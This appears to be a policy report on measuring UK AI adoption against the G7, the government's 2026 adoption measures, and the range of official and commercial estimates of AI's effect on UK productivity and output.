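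For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI, more than double the rate in most official surveys. Executives know about projects anywhere in the company, and one pilot is enough for them to answer yes. Such surveys may also lean towards large firms or weight answers by staff numbers, which can greatly change the result. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each do not, then 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 91 per cent of people work for a firm that does. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which suggests that the high adoption rate is a poor guide to how heavily firms use it.

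| Source | Who answers | What counts as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | 3,503 UK businesses, by telephone | Using at least one AI technology |
| ONS | 38,637 UK businesses; headline for 10 or more staff | Using at least one technology on a list |
| US Census Bureau | US employers outside farming | Use in any business function in the last two weeks |
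| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses | Use in producing goods or delivering services in the last 12 months |
| Eurostat | EU firms with 10 or more staff | Using at least one technology on a list |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI |

### What AI companies can see

AI companies can observe use directly instead of asking people about it. Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report estimates the share of a country's working-age people who use AI, based on data from Microsoft's own products and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Anthropic's Economic Index compares each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, with its share of the world's working-age population. Both cover many more countries than any survey, and each applies the same method to all of them, whereas national statistics lack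 a common method.

These figures are limited because each company sees mainly its own customers. Anthropic's data can understate adoption in a country whose workers prefer a rival's chatbot and overstate it in one with many programmers, who use Claude heavily. Its index also measures the amount of use per head, so a small group of heavy users can raise a country's score. Microsoft has to estimate AI use on devices it cannot see. Neither company can easily tell whether someone using AI at home is working, and both have a commercial interest in showing that adoption is rising.

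The government's claim that Britain is in the top 10 to 15 worldwide is based on these figures, but a world ranking does not show where Britain stands in the G7. Britain could be first in the G7 if the countries above it are mostly small and rich, or third if they include France and Canada. The government did not say which is the case.

Payment records are another kind of observed data. Among US businesses whose spending is visible to the payments company Ramp, 55.9 per cent paid for an AI product in September 2026, nearly three times the Census Bureau's rate, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical, and paying for a product is different from using it. Payment data also miss free tools, which ONS found to be the most common way of getting AI in several British industries, including manufacturing and retail.

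### Where the UK ranks

The table gives the latest figures for 2026 on the measures that allow some comparison. A figure may exist even where the table shows a dash. Eurostat, for example, publishes AI adoption rates for businesses in France and Italy.

| | Businesses, national survey | Businesses with 250 or more staff | Workers using generative AI | Businesses, according to executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
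| UK | 32% (all sizes); 35% (10 or more staff) | 49% | 36% | 71% |
| US | 19.8% | 37% | 43% | 78% |
| Canada | 19.2% | – | – | – |
| Germany | "comparable" with the UK | – | below the UK | – |
| France | – | – | below the UK | – |
| Italy | – | – | below the UK | – |
| Japan | – | – | – | – |

Britain is well ahead of the US and Canada and about level with Germany on the national business surveys, but behind the US on the other two measures that include it. The figures for workers come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and those for executives from Yotzov and colleagues, both as reported by the ONS.

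The British lead over America appears only in the national surveys, and differences in firm size do not explain it. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) puts the American rate at 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, 12 points below the British figure for firms of that size. The mix of industries does not seem to explain the lead either. In information businesses the British rate is around 60 per cent and the American rate about 40, though British statisticians include computer programming in that category and American ones mostly put it elsewhere.

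The remaining difference between the national surveys is in their questions. The US Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, while British firms report what they use in general and, in the ONS survey, choose from a list that may remind them of tools they would otherwise forget. The surveys of workers and executives were designed to compare countries, and the US is seven points ahead in both. Most likely, the British lead in the national figures comes largely from how the two countries ask, and American use is higher.

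If so, the survey of workers is the best available guide to Britain's place. It covers five G7 members, leaving out Canada and Japan, and ranks Britain second, behind the US and ahead of France, Germany and Italy. Canada might well be close to Britain, given how quickly its business adoption rate has risen.

None of these figures measures deep adoption, the kind the government prefers. The ONS has begun to measure it in the UK, but no comparable figures exist for the rest of the G7, so Britain's rank on deep adoption can't be compared with its rank on using AI at all.

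### Whether the UK is gaining

A high rank would satisfy the "leading adopter" version of the pledge, but testing the version in the lecture requires growth rates. Eurostat's yearly survey covers Germany, France and Italy, and outside Europe, Canada has a series that can reasonably be compared with the British ones. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2024) gives Canada's starting point as 6.1 per cent. The yearly rates below treat the two waves of the UK government's survey as a year apart, though the gap was closer to eleven months.

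| Series | From | To | Points a year | Proportional growth a year | Growth in users per non-user a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government survey, 2025 to 2026 | 16% | 32% | 16 | 100% | 147% |
| ONS, September 2023 to June 2026 | 12% | 35% | 8.4 | 48% | 65% |
| Statistics Canada, 2025 to 2026 | 12.2% | 19.2% | 7.0 | 57% | 71% |
| Statistics Canada, 2024 to 2026 | 6.1% | 19.2% | 6.6 | 77% | 91% |

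Britain is growing faster than Canada on every definition of speed in the government's survey. In the ONS series, Britain gained slightly more percentage points a year but grew more slowly in proportion, as in the example of countries A and B. The periods differ, and growth in Britain may have sped up recently, which would favour the government's figures. Still, a minister and a critic could each support their case with an accurate row of the table.

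Comparison with the US is harder because the change of question in November 2025 broke the series. Allen found 68 per cent growth in the year before the break, which is faster than the long-run ONS rate but slower than the doubling in the government's survey. Since then, American growth looks modest. The US Census Bureau reported that between 20 and 23 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, so even if all of them did, the rate would reach only about 23 per cent by November 2026. According to Poleg, who charts the bureau's data, about a fifth of the smallest employers and just over a third of the largest were using AI in August, much as in the spring.

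The share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 41 per cent in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and the St. Louis researchers put it at 43 per cent in early 2026. The ONS comparison, the best measure of where Britain stands, puts the British share at 36 per cent but gives no earlier figure, so it cannot show whether Britain is catching up. Eurostat's yearly figures could show whether British businesses are gaining on those in Germany, France and Italy, but the government's June paper used them only to call Britain comparable with some European peers.

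Interviewers for the government's survey had been working for ten weeks when Reeves gave the lecture, and finished five weeks later, so the doubling it recorded happened almost entirely before the pledge. The survey is useful as a baseline and shows that British adoption was already rising quickly, but ministers cannot fairly present the increase as a result of anything announced on 17 March. A third wave in early 2027, if there is one, would be the first to cover most of a year after the lecture.

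### The statistic that would settle it

Measuring the pledge requires asking one question, in the same words, in all seven countries at the start and end of a stated period. The most practical measure is the share of workers who use AI for their job. The UK would meet the pledge if its share rose by more percentage points than any other G7 country's between early 2026 and, say, spring 2029, shortly before the latest date for the next general election.

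Counting workers avoids distortions from comparing countries with different numbers of tiny firms, and workers know better than head offices how they use AI in their own jobs. It also requires the least new effort, because the St. Louis comparison already covers every G7 country except Canada and Japan and provides a baseline from about the time of the lecture. Percentage points are a compromise. The ratio of users to non-users would be fairer to countries at different stages of adoption, but voters can check percentage points themselves, and the choice makes little difference between countries that start as close together as Britain and the US.

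The measure has two weaknesses. It counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who works with AI all day, so the survey would need to report daily use separately. It also misses systems that run unattended, such as software agents that process invoices overnight, which may come to matter more than chatbots. A matching question asking firms whether AI runs any of their regular processes would catch some of these. The ONS plans to settle its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027, and the AI Economics Institute plans to publish adoption dashboards, so Britain has bodies that could propose such questions to the other six G7 countries.

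Britain could still keep one of ministers' two promises without keeping the other. If the British share rose from 36 to 47 per cent and the American share from 43 to 53, with smaller rises elsewhere, Britain would have had the fastest adoption in the G7, as Reeves wanted, but the US would still be the leading adopter.

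## Government measures to speed up adoption, and what business says is missing

For Britain to rise in any of these rankings, more businesses have to start using AI. In the government's 2026 survey, 65 per cent of businesses without AI cited the lack of a clear business case or proof that it would pay, according to Ingham. Firms that had adopted AI or planned to more often cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of where it could help, which was a barrier for 67 per cent of adopters and 78 per cent of those planning to adopt.

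### Why firms hold back

Businesses without AI may have good reason to hesitate. Only half of adopters reported a rise in productivity, which they described as modest. Costs had fallen for 24 per cent of adopters and risen for 9 per cent, while 64 per cent had seen no immediate financial effect. Adopters most commonly used AI for administration, so a roofer who writes few emails probably has less to gain than an estate agent.

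When firms see no business case for AI, ministers can treat this as a lack of information and show them what others have achieved. That works if the firms underestimate what AI would do for them. If the return is small, accurate information will confirm their doubts, and they need a better product or help reorganising their work.

When the UK government set out its adoption measures in June 2026, it relied on older figures from a 2025 survey, reported in DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). In that survey, 71 per cent of firms cited a lack of identified uses for AI, and 60 per cent cited limited skills. It is hard to tell whether either problem has eased since, because the 2026 figures combine the two answers and report firms that use AI separately from those that only plan to.

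Cost was the most common obstacle among the small and medium-sized firms surveyed for Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, at 53 per cent, ahead of skills at 46, privacy at 38 and time at 37, according to SME Web. But in the government's 2025 survey, 90 per cent of large organisations called high cost a significant barrier, compared with 72 per cent of the smallest businesses. One likely reason is that a florist can start with a free chatbot, while a bank has to connect AI to old computer systems and check that the result is safe.

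The Next Web (2026) reported from ONS data that 41 per cent of businesses saw no barriers to using AI. Some of them probably already use it as much as they want to, and others may never have considered it. A grant or training course is unlikely to change much for either group.

### What the AI Champions found

Ministers appointed eight industry figures as "AI Champions" to work out how to overcome these barriers in the Industrial Strategy's eight sectors, which the government expects to contribute most to growth. Six of the Champions published plans on 8 June 2026, the day of the government's AI Adoption Summit. The table draws on the summaries in the UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) and on the government's response.

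| Sector | Champion | Main obstacles | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Chris Dungey | Moving from trials to regular use in complex, safety-critical plants | "Lighthouse" factories that use AI at full scale and show others how |
| Clean energy (interim plan) | Lucy Yu | Poor data, unclear governance | Full recommendations due in summer 2026 |
| Creative industries | Sally Davies | Skills, cost, worries about intellectual property | Courses for workers and managers |
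| Digital and technologies | Katie Gallagher | Fitting AI into everyday work | A library of uses that have worked |
| Life sciences | Dave Hallett | Access to health data, computing power, training | A consortium to pool research data |
| Professional and business services | Shaheen Sayed | Lack of in-house expertise, limited investment | A modelling tool to estimate AI's effect before a firm pays for it |

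Several Champions described firms that had tried AI but could not get from a trial to regular use. Dungey argued that manufacturers now struggled with deploying AI rather than inventing it, and that success can depend less on the AI model than on whether workers can interpret its output and act on it. In professional services, Sayed found that employees were taking up AI quickly while changes led by senior managers lagged. Gallagher wrote in the UK government's *AI Adoption Plan* for the digital sector that British firms seem to use AI less intensively than American ones, although Britain has one of Europe's highest adoption rates.

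The remaining two Champions, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, covered financial services. Their *AI Adoption Plan* made ten recommendations to firms, regulators and the government. The Treasury published the plan on 14 July and accepted the recommendations, according to Freshfields' *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). The government had only welcomed the other plans, describing them as independent and not formally part of its strategy.

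Defence is the eighth sector. In June, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said it saw no evidence that a defence plan was coming (*Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, 2026).

On 16 November the government corrected an error in the creative industries plan and brought its figures into line with ONS methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026). The June summary's figure of 51 per cent for AI use among creative businesses may therefore be out of date.

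### The summit package

At the summit the government promised "over £200 million" to support adoption. Its June paper lists £100m of grants to test AI products, £20m for an Early Careers Jobs Alliance and £4m for AI scholarships, which total £124m. It also lists £200m for TechFirst, a programme that teaches young people technology skills. The four items add up to £324m, so most of the TechFirst money must be outside the package. The rest of the promised money, at least £76m, is either part of TechFirst or has no named scheme.

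| Measure | Barrier it addresses | Money | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge AI grants | No proven business case | £100m | Fund announced in June 2026 |
| Pro-Worker Adoption Prize | Too few good examples | No figure given | Launched in June, with a shortlist of 50 to follow |
| AI Skills Boost | Skills | No figure given | Over 1.7 million courses by April 2026 |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | Fears about entry-level jobs | £20m | First report due in autumn 2026, last in summer 2027 |
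| Advisory AI Growth Lab | Unclear rules | No figure given | Applications due to open in summer 2026 |
| AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium | Lack of trust | No figure given | Code of ethics due in its first year |
| AI Growth Zones | Local skills and business support | £5m a zone | Five zones by January 2026 |

Apart from the number of courses, the last column lists only launches and due dates, which give little indication of whether the schemes work. The 2026 survey came too early to measure their effect, but if the package helps, fewer firms in the next survey should report that they lack skills or cannot see a business case.

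In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves named three barriers: access to data, uncertainty about regulation, and difficulty in bringing new products to market. She did not list the missing business case or the shortage of skills, perhaps because a Chancellor probably hears more from banks and software companies than from hotels.

Her examples also suited that audience. On data, she cited the Creative Content Exchange, which is testing how national cultural institutions could share their content securely and on commercial terms. On bringing products to market, she cited "agentic payments", in which AI software pays for things on a customer's behalf. Both could create valuable businesses, but neither would do much to persuade a sceptical shopkeeper to use AI.

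### Trials and examples

Bridge AI comes closest to supplying the missing business case, because it can show companies how a product performed at a similar business, which is much better evidence than a salesperson's promise. Innovate UK runs the scheme, and in June the government focused it on the Industrial Strategy sectors. An AI company and a business that might use its product apply together for a grant, then test the product in the business's normal operations. A food manufacturer might let forecasting software set its orders for some weeks and compare the waste with that of earlier weeks.

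The government wants the fund to promote products from British AI companies, which puts domestic suppliers ahead of the fastest possible adoption. The fund is also small. If the average grant were £50,000, it would pay for 2,000 trials in a country with more than five million businesses. Most of the effect would have to come from firms that read about the results, and they could trust those results only if Innovate UK published the failures along with the successes. Innovate UK's *Unlocking UK Economic Growth through AI* (2026) reported that organisations that had succeeded with AI treated it as part of a wider change to the business, but its case studies of successes cannot show whether organisations that failed did the same.

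The government cited a DSIT-supported review of research on technology adoption. The reviewers found that earlier schemes in which firms learn from their peers had generally been effective, in Britain and abroad. The June paper does not give the size of the effects. The finding gives some support to the lighthouse factories, where managers can watch AI at work and question the people who run it. It gives less support to Gallagher's library of uses, because reading a case study is a weak substitute for talking to a competitor who has adopted AI.

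The Pro-Worker Adoption Prize also relies on examples. Judges will choose three winners that have used AI to make workers more capable or to create new kinds of work, and business-school professors will write teaching material about them. This could be useful, but a prize selects exceptional organisations, and a firm deciding whether to spend money on AI needs to know what happens at a typical one.

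The government also claimed that support for particular sectors has more effect than support for the whole economy. The survey evidence it cited shows that barriers differ by sector. In 2025, for example, firms in finance and real estate were especially likely to see unclear regulation as a significant barrier (81 per cent). These differences are a good reason to expect targeted support to work better, but the survey did not measure whether it does.

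### AI Skills Boost

AI Skills Boost is the largest measure by number of people, and is not aimed at any particular sector. It offers free online training to every adult in the UK, and the government is using it to reach its target of training 10 million workers. An earlier version of the plan aimed for 7.5 million, through a partnership with companies including Amazon, BT, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sage, according to SME Web. Several of these companies sell AI products, so they benefit if workers learn on their tools.

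The progress figure of 1.7 million is the number of courses taken, not the number of workers trained, so someone who took five courses would be counted five times. Even if every course had gone to a different person, the scheme would still need to reach another 8.3 million people by the end of 2030, or about 150,000 a month. The government described the courses as "delivered", which doesn't make clear how many people finished them.

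People who complete an AI course may still not use AI at work. An accounts clerk might learn to write good prompts and then return to an office that bans chatbots or has not worked out how to use them. The second case is probably common, since many firms told the government in 2025 that they had not identified a use for AI. Managers also need to know which part of the business to change and how to tell whether the change worked, and a general course for all adults is unlikely to teach them that.

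The government could, at little extra cost, find out what the training achieves. It could invite randomly selected employers to use a new course a few months before the rest, then compare how much the two groups use AI and for what. A clear difference would be far better evidence that the training works than a larger number of courses.

TechFirst, a longer-term measure, includes AI and technology training for 400,000 young people in the most disadvantaged schools. Most of them will not affect how British firms use AI until they start work.

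### The AI Growth Lab and the testing law

Nearly 60 per cent of responses to the government's 2025 Technology Adoption Review mentioned uncertainty about policy and regulation. This figure probably overstates the problem for business in general, because people who answer such consultations tend to have a complaint, but the problem is serious for some professions.

The AI Growth Lab began with one of these, legal services. A company might sell a tool that reads the documents for a house sale and flags legal problems in minutes instead of hours. Before using it, a conveyancer (who handles the legal side of property sales) needs to know whether sharing the documents would breach client confidentiality and how fully they must be able to explain the tool's conclusions. In the Lab, regulators and firms work through such questions together and produce guidance. techUK expected the government to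 extend the model to other sectors later in 2026.

The Lab that Reeves launched in June is advisory, so it can explain rules but not relax them. The power to relax them, which she promised in March, requires an Act of Parliament. At the summit she said the Business Secretary would introduce the legislation in the autumn.

The advisory Lab may help more firms than the new powers, even though the law is the more ambitious measure. The powers would help firms whose products are illegal under current rules, but most of the evidence the government has published concerns firms that are unsure whether their products are legal, which advice can help. The Lab also carries less risk, since the rules that the powers would relax may protect people.

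techUK supported the idea but cautioned that some of Britain's regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, have worked better than others. It warned that a badly designed Lab could "add another layer of process", and wanted the Labs to tackle problems that many industries share. Reeves cited record applications to an AI sandbox at the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator of financial firms. That is a sign of demand, but not of what firms gained from taking part.

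Even when rules are clear, buyers need to be able to tell whether an AI product does what its maker promises. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional institute for computing, aims to develop a profession of independent checkers. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an outline of the information checkers need from clients. A certification scheme might follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

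### Growth Zones and government offices

AI Growth Zones play only a small part in adoption because their data centres could relieve a shortage of computing power, which is not among the leading barriers in either government survey. A law firm, for example, can use a chatbot without a data centre nearby. Hallett did report such a shortage in life sciences, where researchers run very large models.

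The state's own use of AI could matter more, because the government can publish the results. Reeves told the summit that the Treasury was using AI for routine tasks and had begun to introduce AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, for coding and analysis. HMRC, the tax authority, was expanding its use of generative AI in customer service. The £10bn for the NHS's digital systems was helping to pay for software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. She gave no figures for time or money saved.

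If HMRC published how long it took to answer taxpayers' questions before and after it introduced AI, it would give other employers the kind of proof that most non-adopters say they lack.

### What business says is missing

techUK called the June package "a credible set of delivery mechanisms", but added that delivery was the real test. Business groups' other criticisms mostly concern management, small firms and finance.

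Management may matter most. The government cited ONS research showing that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI. Good management may not be the whole cause, since well-run firms also tend to be larger and richer, but the research fits what Sayed found about senior managers in professional services. Ministers accepted that management is a problem but left most of the work of improving it to companies, calling on business to "lead from the front". None of the spending in the June paper is specifically for managers, and the closest it comes is the teaching material from the prize.

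A UK government report on AI skills found that limited capacity, cost and lack of awareness affect small firms disproportionately. Ministers say the package is for businesses "of all sizes" and that the training is free. But Bridge AI, the largest new fund for trying AI, now concentrates on the eight Industrial Strategy sectors. For its 2026 survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote case studies of a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer, an outdoor play charity and an event venue, among others. None of these five clearly belongs to one of the eight sectors, so the fund is unlikely to reach businesses like them.

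Reeves's reply on finance was aimed at technology companies. She cited wider tax relief for growing firms that give their staff shares, and a £150m investment by the state-owned British Business Bank in a fund for AI hardware companies. A printing firm that wants to spend £30,000 on installing AI gets nothing from either. Dungey's plan for manufacturers comes closer to meeting that need, with public and private money for each stage from first trial to full use. The government said only that it expected the package to support the Champions' leading proposals.

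The CBI, which represents large employers, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman called for better tracking of what happens after an announcement. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), their joint report, lists unclear business cases, fragmented guidance and skills shortages as barriers, and recommends making a named person or body accountable for each action. techUK formed a coalition with seven other trade and professional bodies, including the manufacturers' group Make UK, partly to hold ministers to their promises.

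The government responded with quarterly meetings with the Champions to check progress. This is reasonable, but it depends on ministers staying interested, and the Chancellor who launched the package left six weeks after the summit. The meetings would also work better if each scheme had published targets, because ministers set few numbers outside training that the Champions could hold them to.

Eight months after the lecture, the British Chambers of Commerce (2026) published its collection of 29 essays on adoption, with a foreword by Narayan. In one essay, Catherine Wilks of the accountancy firm BDO examined why enthusiasm for AI had not always led to financial returns, and argued that firms should judge projects by business objectives instead of counting experiments. Most adopters in the survey had likewise seen no immediate financial effect.

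Much of the collection advises employers rather than criticising ministers. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, called her essay "The real AI challenge is not technology. It is change", and Nisreen Ameen of the University of Reading called hers "Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability". Neither sells AI, unlike the contributors from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, who had a commercial reason to urge firms to use more of it.

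Several writers did call for government action. Ed de Minckwitz of the software company ServiceNow argued that the government should transform its own systems and serve as a proving ground for AI. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wanted regulators to have the capacity to enforce the rules and the benefits to reach beyond a few businesses, sectors and places. Stephen Kelly of the software company Cirata wanted British organisations, including the government, to buy more confidently from innovative firms.

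The British Chambers of Commerce asked ministers for help with skills and adoption early in the year, when it surveyed 668 mostly small and medium-sized firms, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*. It asked again on 3 December. Firms reported that AI saved staff time, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026), but smaller ones still needed more help with the money, technical knowledge and skilled staff to introduce it.

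## How much AI is expected to add to the UK economy

Firms told the British Chambers of Commerce that AI saved staff time, and ministers hope such savings will lead to national growth. An employee who finishes a task sooner can do other useful work, so the firm produces more per hour. To estimate the effect on a whole economy, economists usually multiply the share of tasks that AI can speed up, the saving on each of those tasks, and the share of firms that use AI for them. They then estimate how many years the technology will take to spread.

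Suppose AI can help with half the tasks in accountancy and raises productivity in those tasks by 30 per cent. A firm that uses it fully becomes about 15 per cent more productive. If 40 per cent of accountancy firms use it fully, the industry's productivity rises by 6 per cent. If the industry makes up a tenth of the economy, national output rises by 0.6 per cent.

### How the OECD reaches 0.4 to 1.3 points

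The government's forecasts start from work by four OECD economists. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain over ten years. The range was the same for the US and 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan.

The estimated saving on each task came from experiments on workers, which had found gains of about 14 per cent in customer service and up to 56 per cent in coding. The three most precise results averaged 30 per cent. A task counted as exposed to AI if AI could make it significantly faster. In finance, IT and professional services, 50 per cent of tasks were exposed with the language models of 2023 alone, and up to 80 per cent with extra software built on them. In farming, mining and construction, the range was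 about 10 to 30 per cent.

The economists count a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, a much stricter definition than the one behind most headline figures. Britain had no comparable survey figure, so they estimated one from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They then projected future adoption by assuming it would follow S-shaped curves like those of earlier technologies.

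The table uses the OECD paper's UK figures as DSIT interpreted them in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026). Adoption starts at 5 per cent in 2024.

| Scenario | Adoption in 2034 | What AI can do | Extra growth a year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, like electricity | 30% | 2023 models | 0.39 points | 4.0% |
| Medium, like computers and the internet | 47% | 2023 models with extra software | 0.97 points | 10.1% |
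| Fast, like mobile phones | 60% | 2023 models with extra software | 1.27 points | 13.5% |

Multiplying the three numbers gives a gain in total factor productivity. When work becomes cheaper, firms also invest more, which raises output per worker further. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an earlier OECD paper on the US, converted a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in total factor productivity into 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity, about half as much again. The same method reproduces the slow British scenario. A 30 per cent saving on about 35 per cent of tasks in an extra 25 per cent of firms raises total factor productivity by 2.6 per cent, and investment brings the gain in labour productivity to nearly 4 per cent over the decade.

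The result depends more on adoption than on any other assumption the economists varied. If AI were no better than the 2023 models, raising adoption in 2034 from 30 to 60 per cent would lift the gain from 0.39 to about 0.86 percentage points a year. Adding the extra software while keeping adoption at 30 per cent would lift it only to about 0.58.

But the 30 per cent saving is the same in every scenario, and the result rises or falls in proportion to it. If the typical saving were the 14 per cent found in customer service, the range would shrink to about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This is plausible, because experimenters tend to choose tasks that suit AI, and only half of British adopters have reported any rise in productivity. The estimate could also be too low, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023 and the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which Reeves emphasised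 in her lecture.

### The official figures

The government's first widely quoted figure was much larger, a gain of £400bn by 2030. It appeared in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) traces the figure to a 2023 study that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Public First wrote that AI could create over £400bn in value "under the right conditions".

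A gain of that size in 2030 would make the economy about 14 per cent larger than DSIT's baseline for that year. AI would have to add 2.2 percentage points a year to growth from 2024 to get there, well above the OECD's fastest scenario. "Value" can also include benefits that are not part of gross value added (GVA).

The government used two incompatible estimates in November 2025. Its AI skills report, *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), repeated the £400bn figure on 4 November and cited Public First's Google study as the source. On 17 November, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the OECD's range was equivalent to £55bn to £140bn of extra GVA in 2030.

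Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on AI, asked for the evidence behind the £400bn. Narayan, by then in the cabinet as AI minister, replied on 26 October 2026 with the lower range, confirmed Google's role and called the new estimates "hugely uncertain". According to Stan, the government's central estimate is £120bn, and Narayan's answer did not withdraw the £400bn.

The government was not always careful with the lower figures either. A January 2026 government press release gave only the top of the range, "up to £140 billion". At the June summit Reeves promised up to £140bn "by 2035", although the government paper published for the summit gave 2030.

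### Working the sum

Britain's GVA was £2,568bn in 2024. The table shows how much larger it would be if AI added 0.4 or 1.3 percentage points to growth every year from then on, ignoring growth from other sources. Each figure is the extra output in that year alone.

| Year | At 0.4 points a year | At 1.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | £41bn | £136bn |
| 2029 | £52bn | £171bn |
| 2030 | £62bn | £207bn |
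| 2034 | £105bn | £354bn |
| 2035 | £115bn | £392bn |

The lower rate gives £55bn after a little over five years and the higher rate gives £140bn after a little over four, so the two rates don't produce the government's range in the same year. DSIT got both figures for 2030 by assuming that most of the gain comes late. In its medium scenario, adoption grows by the same percentage every year and reaches 19.2 per cent in 2030, about 41 per cent of its 2034 level. DSIT therefore counted 41 per cent of the ten-year gain of 10.1 per cent, which is 4.1 per cent. That is £117bn of the £2,840bn GVA forecast for 2030, and is evidently the source of the £120bn figure.

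The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the adoption curve. If adoption had risen in a straight line, 60 per cent of the gain would have arrived by 2030, and the estimate for the same scenario would have been £172bn.

DSIT's method also overstates the gain. The OECD's extra growth comes from the rise in adoption after 2024, but DSIT scaled it by the total level of adoption, including the 5 per cent of firms that already used AI. As a result, its formula produces a gain of about £28bn in 2024, when the gain should be zero. Counting only the rise in adoption lowers the medium estimate for 2030 from £117bn to about £97bn, and the range from £55–140bn to about £44–120bn.

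Reeves probably misstated the date. A gain of £140bn in 2035 would need only about half a percentage point of extra growth a year, which is close to the bottom of the OECD's range, so £140bn makes no sense as an upper limit.

### Lower and higher estimates

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the official Budget forecasts, is much more cautious than ministers. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published two days after Narayan's answer, it expected AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. Even if AI had added that much every year from 2024, the gain in 2030 would be about £34bn, below the bottom of the government's range.

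The choice of estimate matters for tax and spending. The OBR has calculated that if annual productivity growth were half a percentage point higher, annual borrowing would be about £50bn lower by 2030–31, and that if growth were half a point lower, borrowing would be about £40bn higher. A Chancellor who planned on the OECD's medium scenario would expect a windfall that is not in the official forecast.

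In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (2026), IMF staff Bellon, Deb and colleagues modelled Britain separately and estimated that after ten years AI would raise total factor productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by about 8 per cent. Output rises much more than productivity because firms in the model invest heavily in response to cheaper AI. The researchers noted that the output figure may overstate what Britain itself produces if much of that investment goes on services from foreign suppliers.

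Their work also suggests that halving the uncertainty about regulation would add 1.7 percentage points to output after ten years, and that halving the extra pay AI specialists command, by training more of them or admitting more from abroad, would add 1.6. Subsidies for adoption would lose their effect over time because AI is getting cheaper anyway. That is a reason to prefer the advisory AI Growth Lab to grants.

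Some of the highest estimates come from organisations with an interest in selling AI. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, published under Microsoft's brand, puts the combined gain from AI and cloud computing at over £550bn by 2035. *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, by the consultancy BCG, estimates a total gain of £400bn to £1tn over a decade. At BCG's lower rate of 0.3 percentage points a year, the extra output in the tenth year would be about £78bn. BCG's £400bn is therefore a much smaller claim than the £400bn in the action plan.

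In July 2025, Treasury minister Lord Livermore cited a higher figure, an IMF estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025). Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Treasury was using the OECD's range by the October 2026 Budget.

| Estimate | What it measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, mainly for the US | Labour productivity | 0.1 |
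| OBR | Productivity, by the medium term | 0.2 |
| Misch and colleagues, at the IMF | Total factor productivity | 0.1–0.5 |
| Bellon and colleagues | Total factor productivity | 0.14 |
| Bellon and colleagues | Output | 0.8 |
| BCG | Productivity | 0.3–0.8 |
| OECD | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, mainly for the US | Labour productivity | About 1 |
| IMF figure quoted by Livermore | Productivity | Up to 1.5 |
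| Public First, for AI and cloud | GDP | About 2 |

The economist Daron Acemoglu devised the method that the OECD adapted, and his result is the lowest in the table. He assumed that AI saves 27 per cent per task, close to the OECD's 30, so most of the gap between their results must come from how much of the economy's work they assume AI will reach. Estimates of the share of tasks that AI could support range from 23 to 80 per cent. Better evidence on how firms use AI could settle that disagreement, but better experiments on individual workers will not.

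### What the productivity figures show so far

UK output per hour was 2.5 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and output per worker was 2.0 per cent higher, according to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026). That release was the first to use a new way of measuring working hours for the headline figures.

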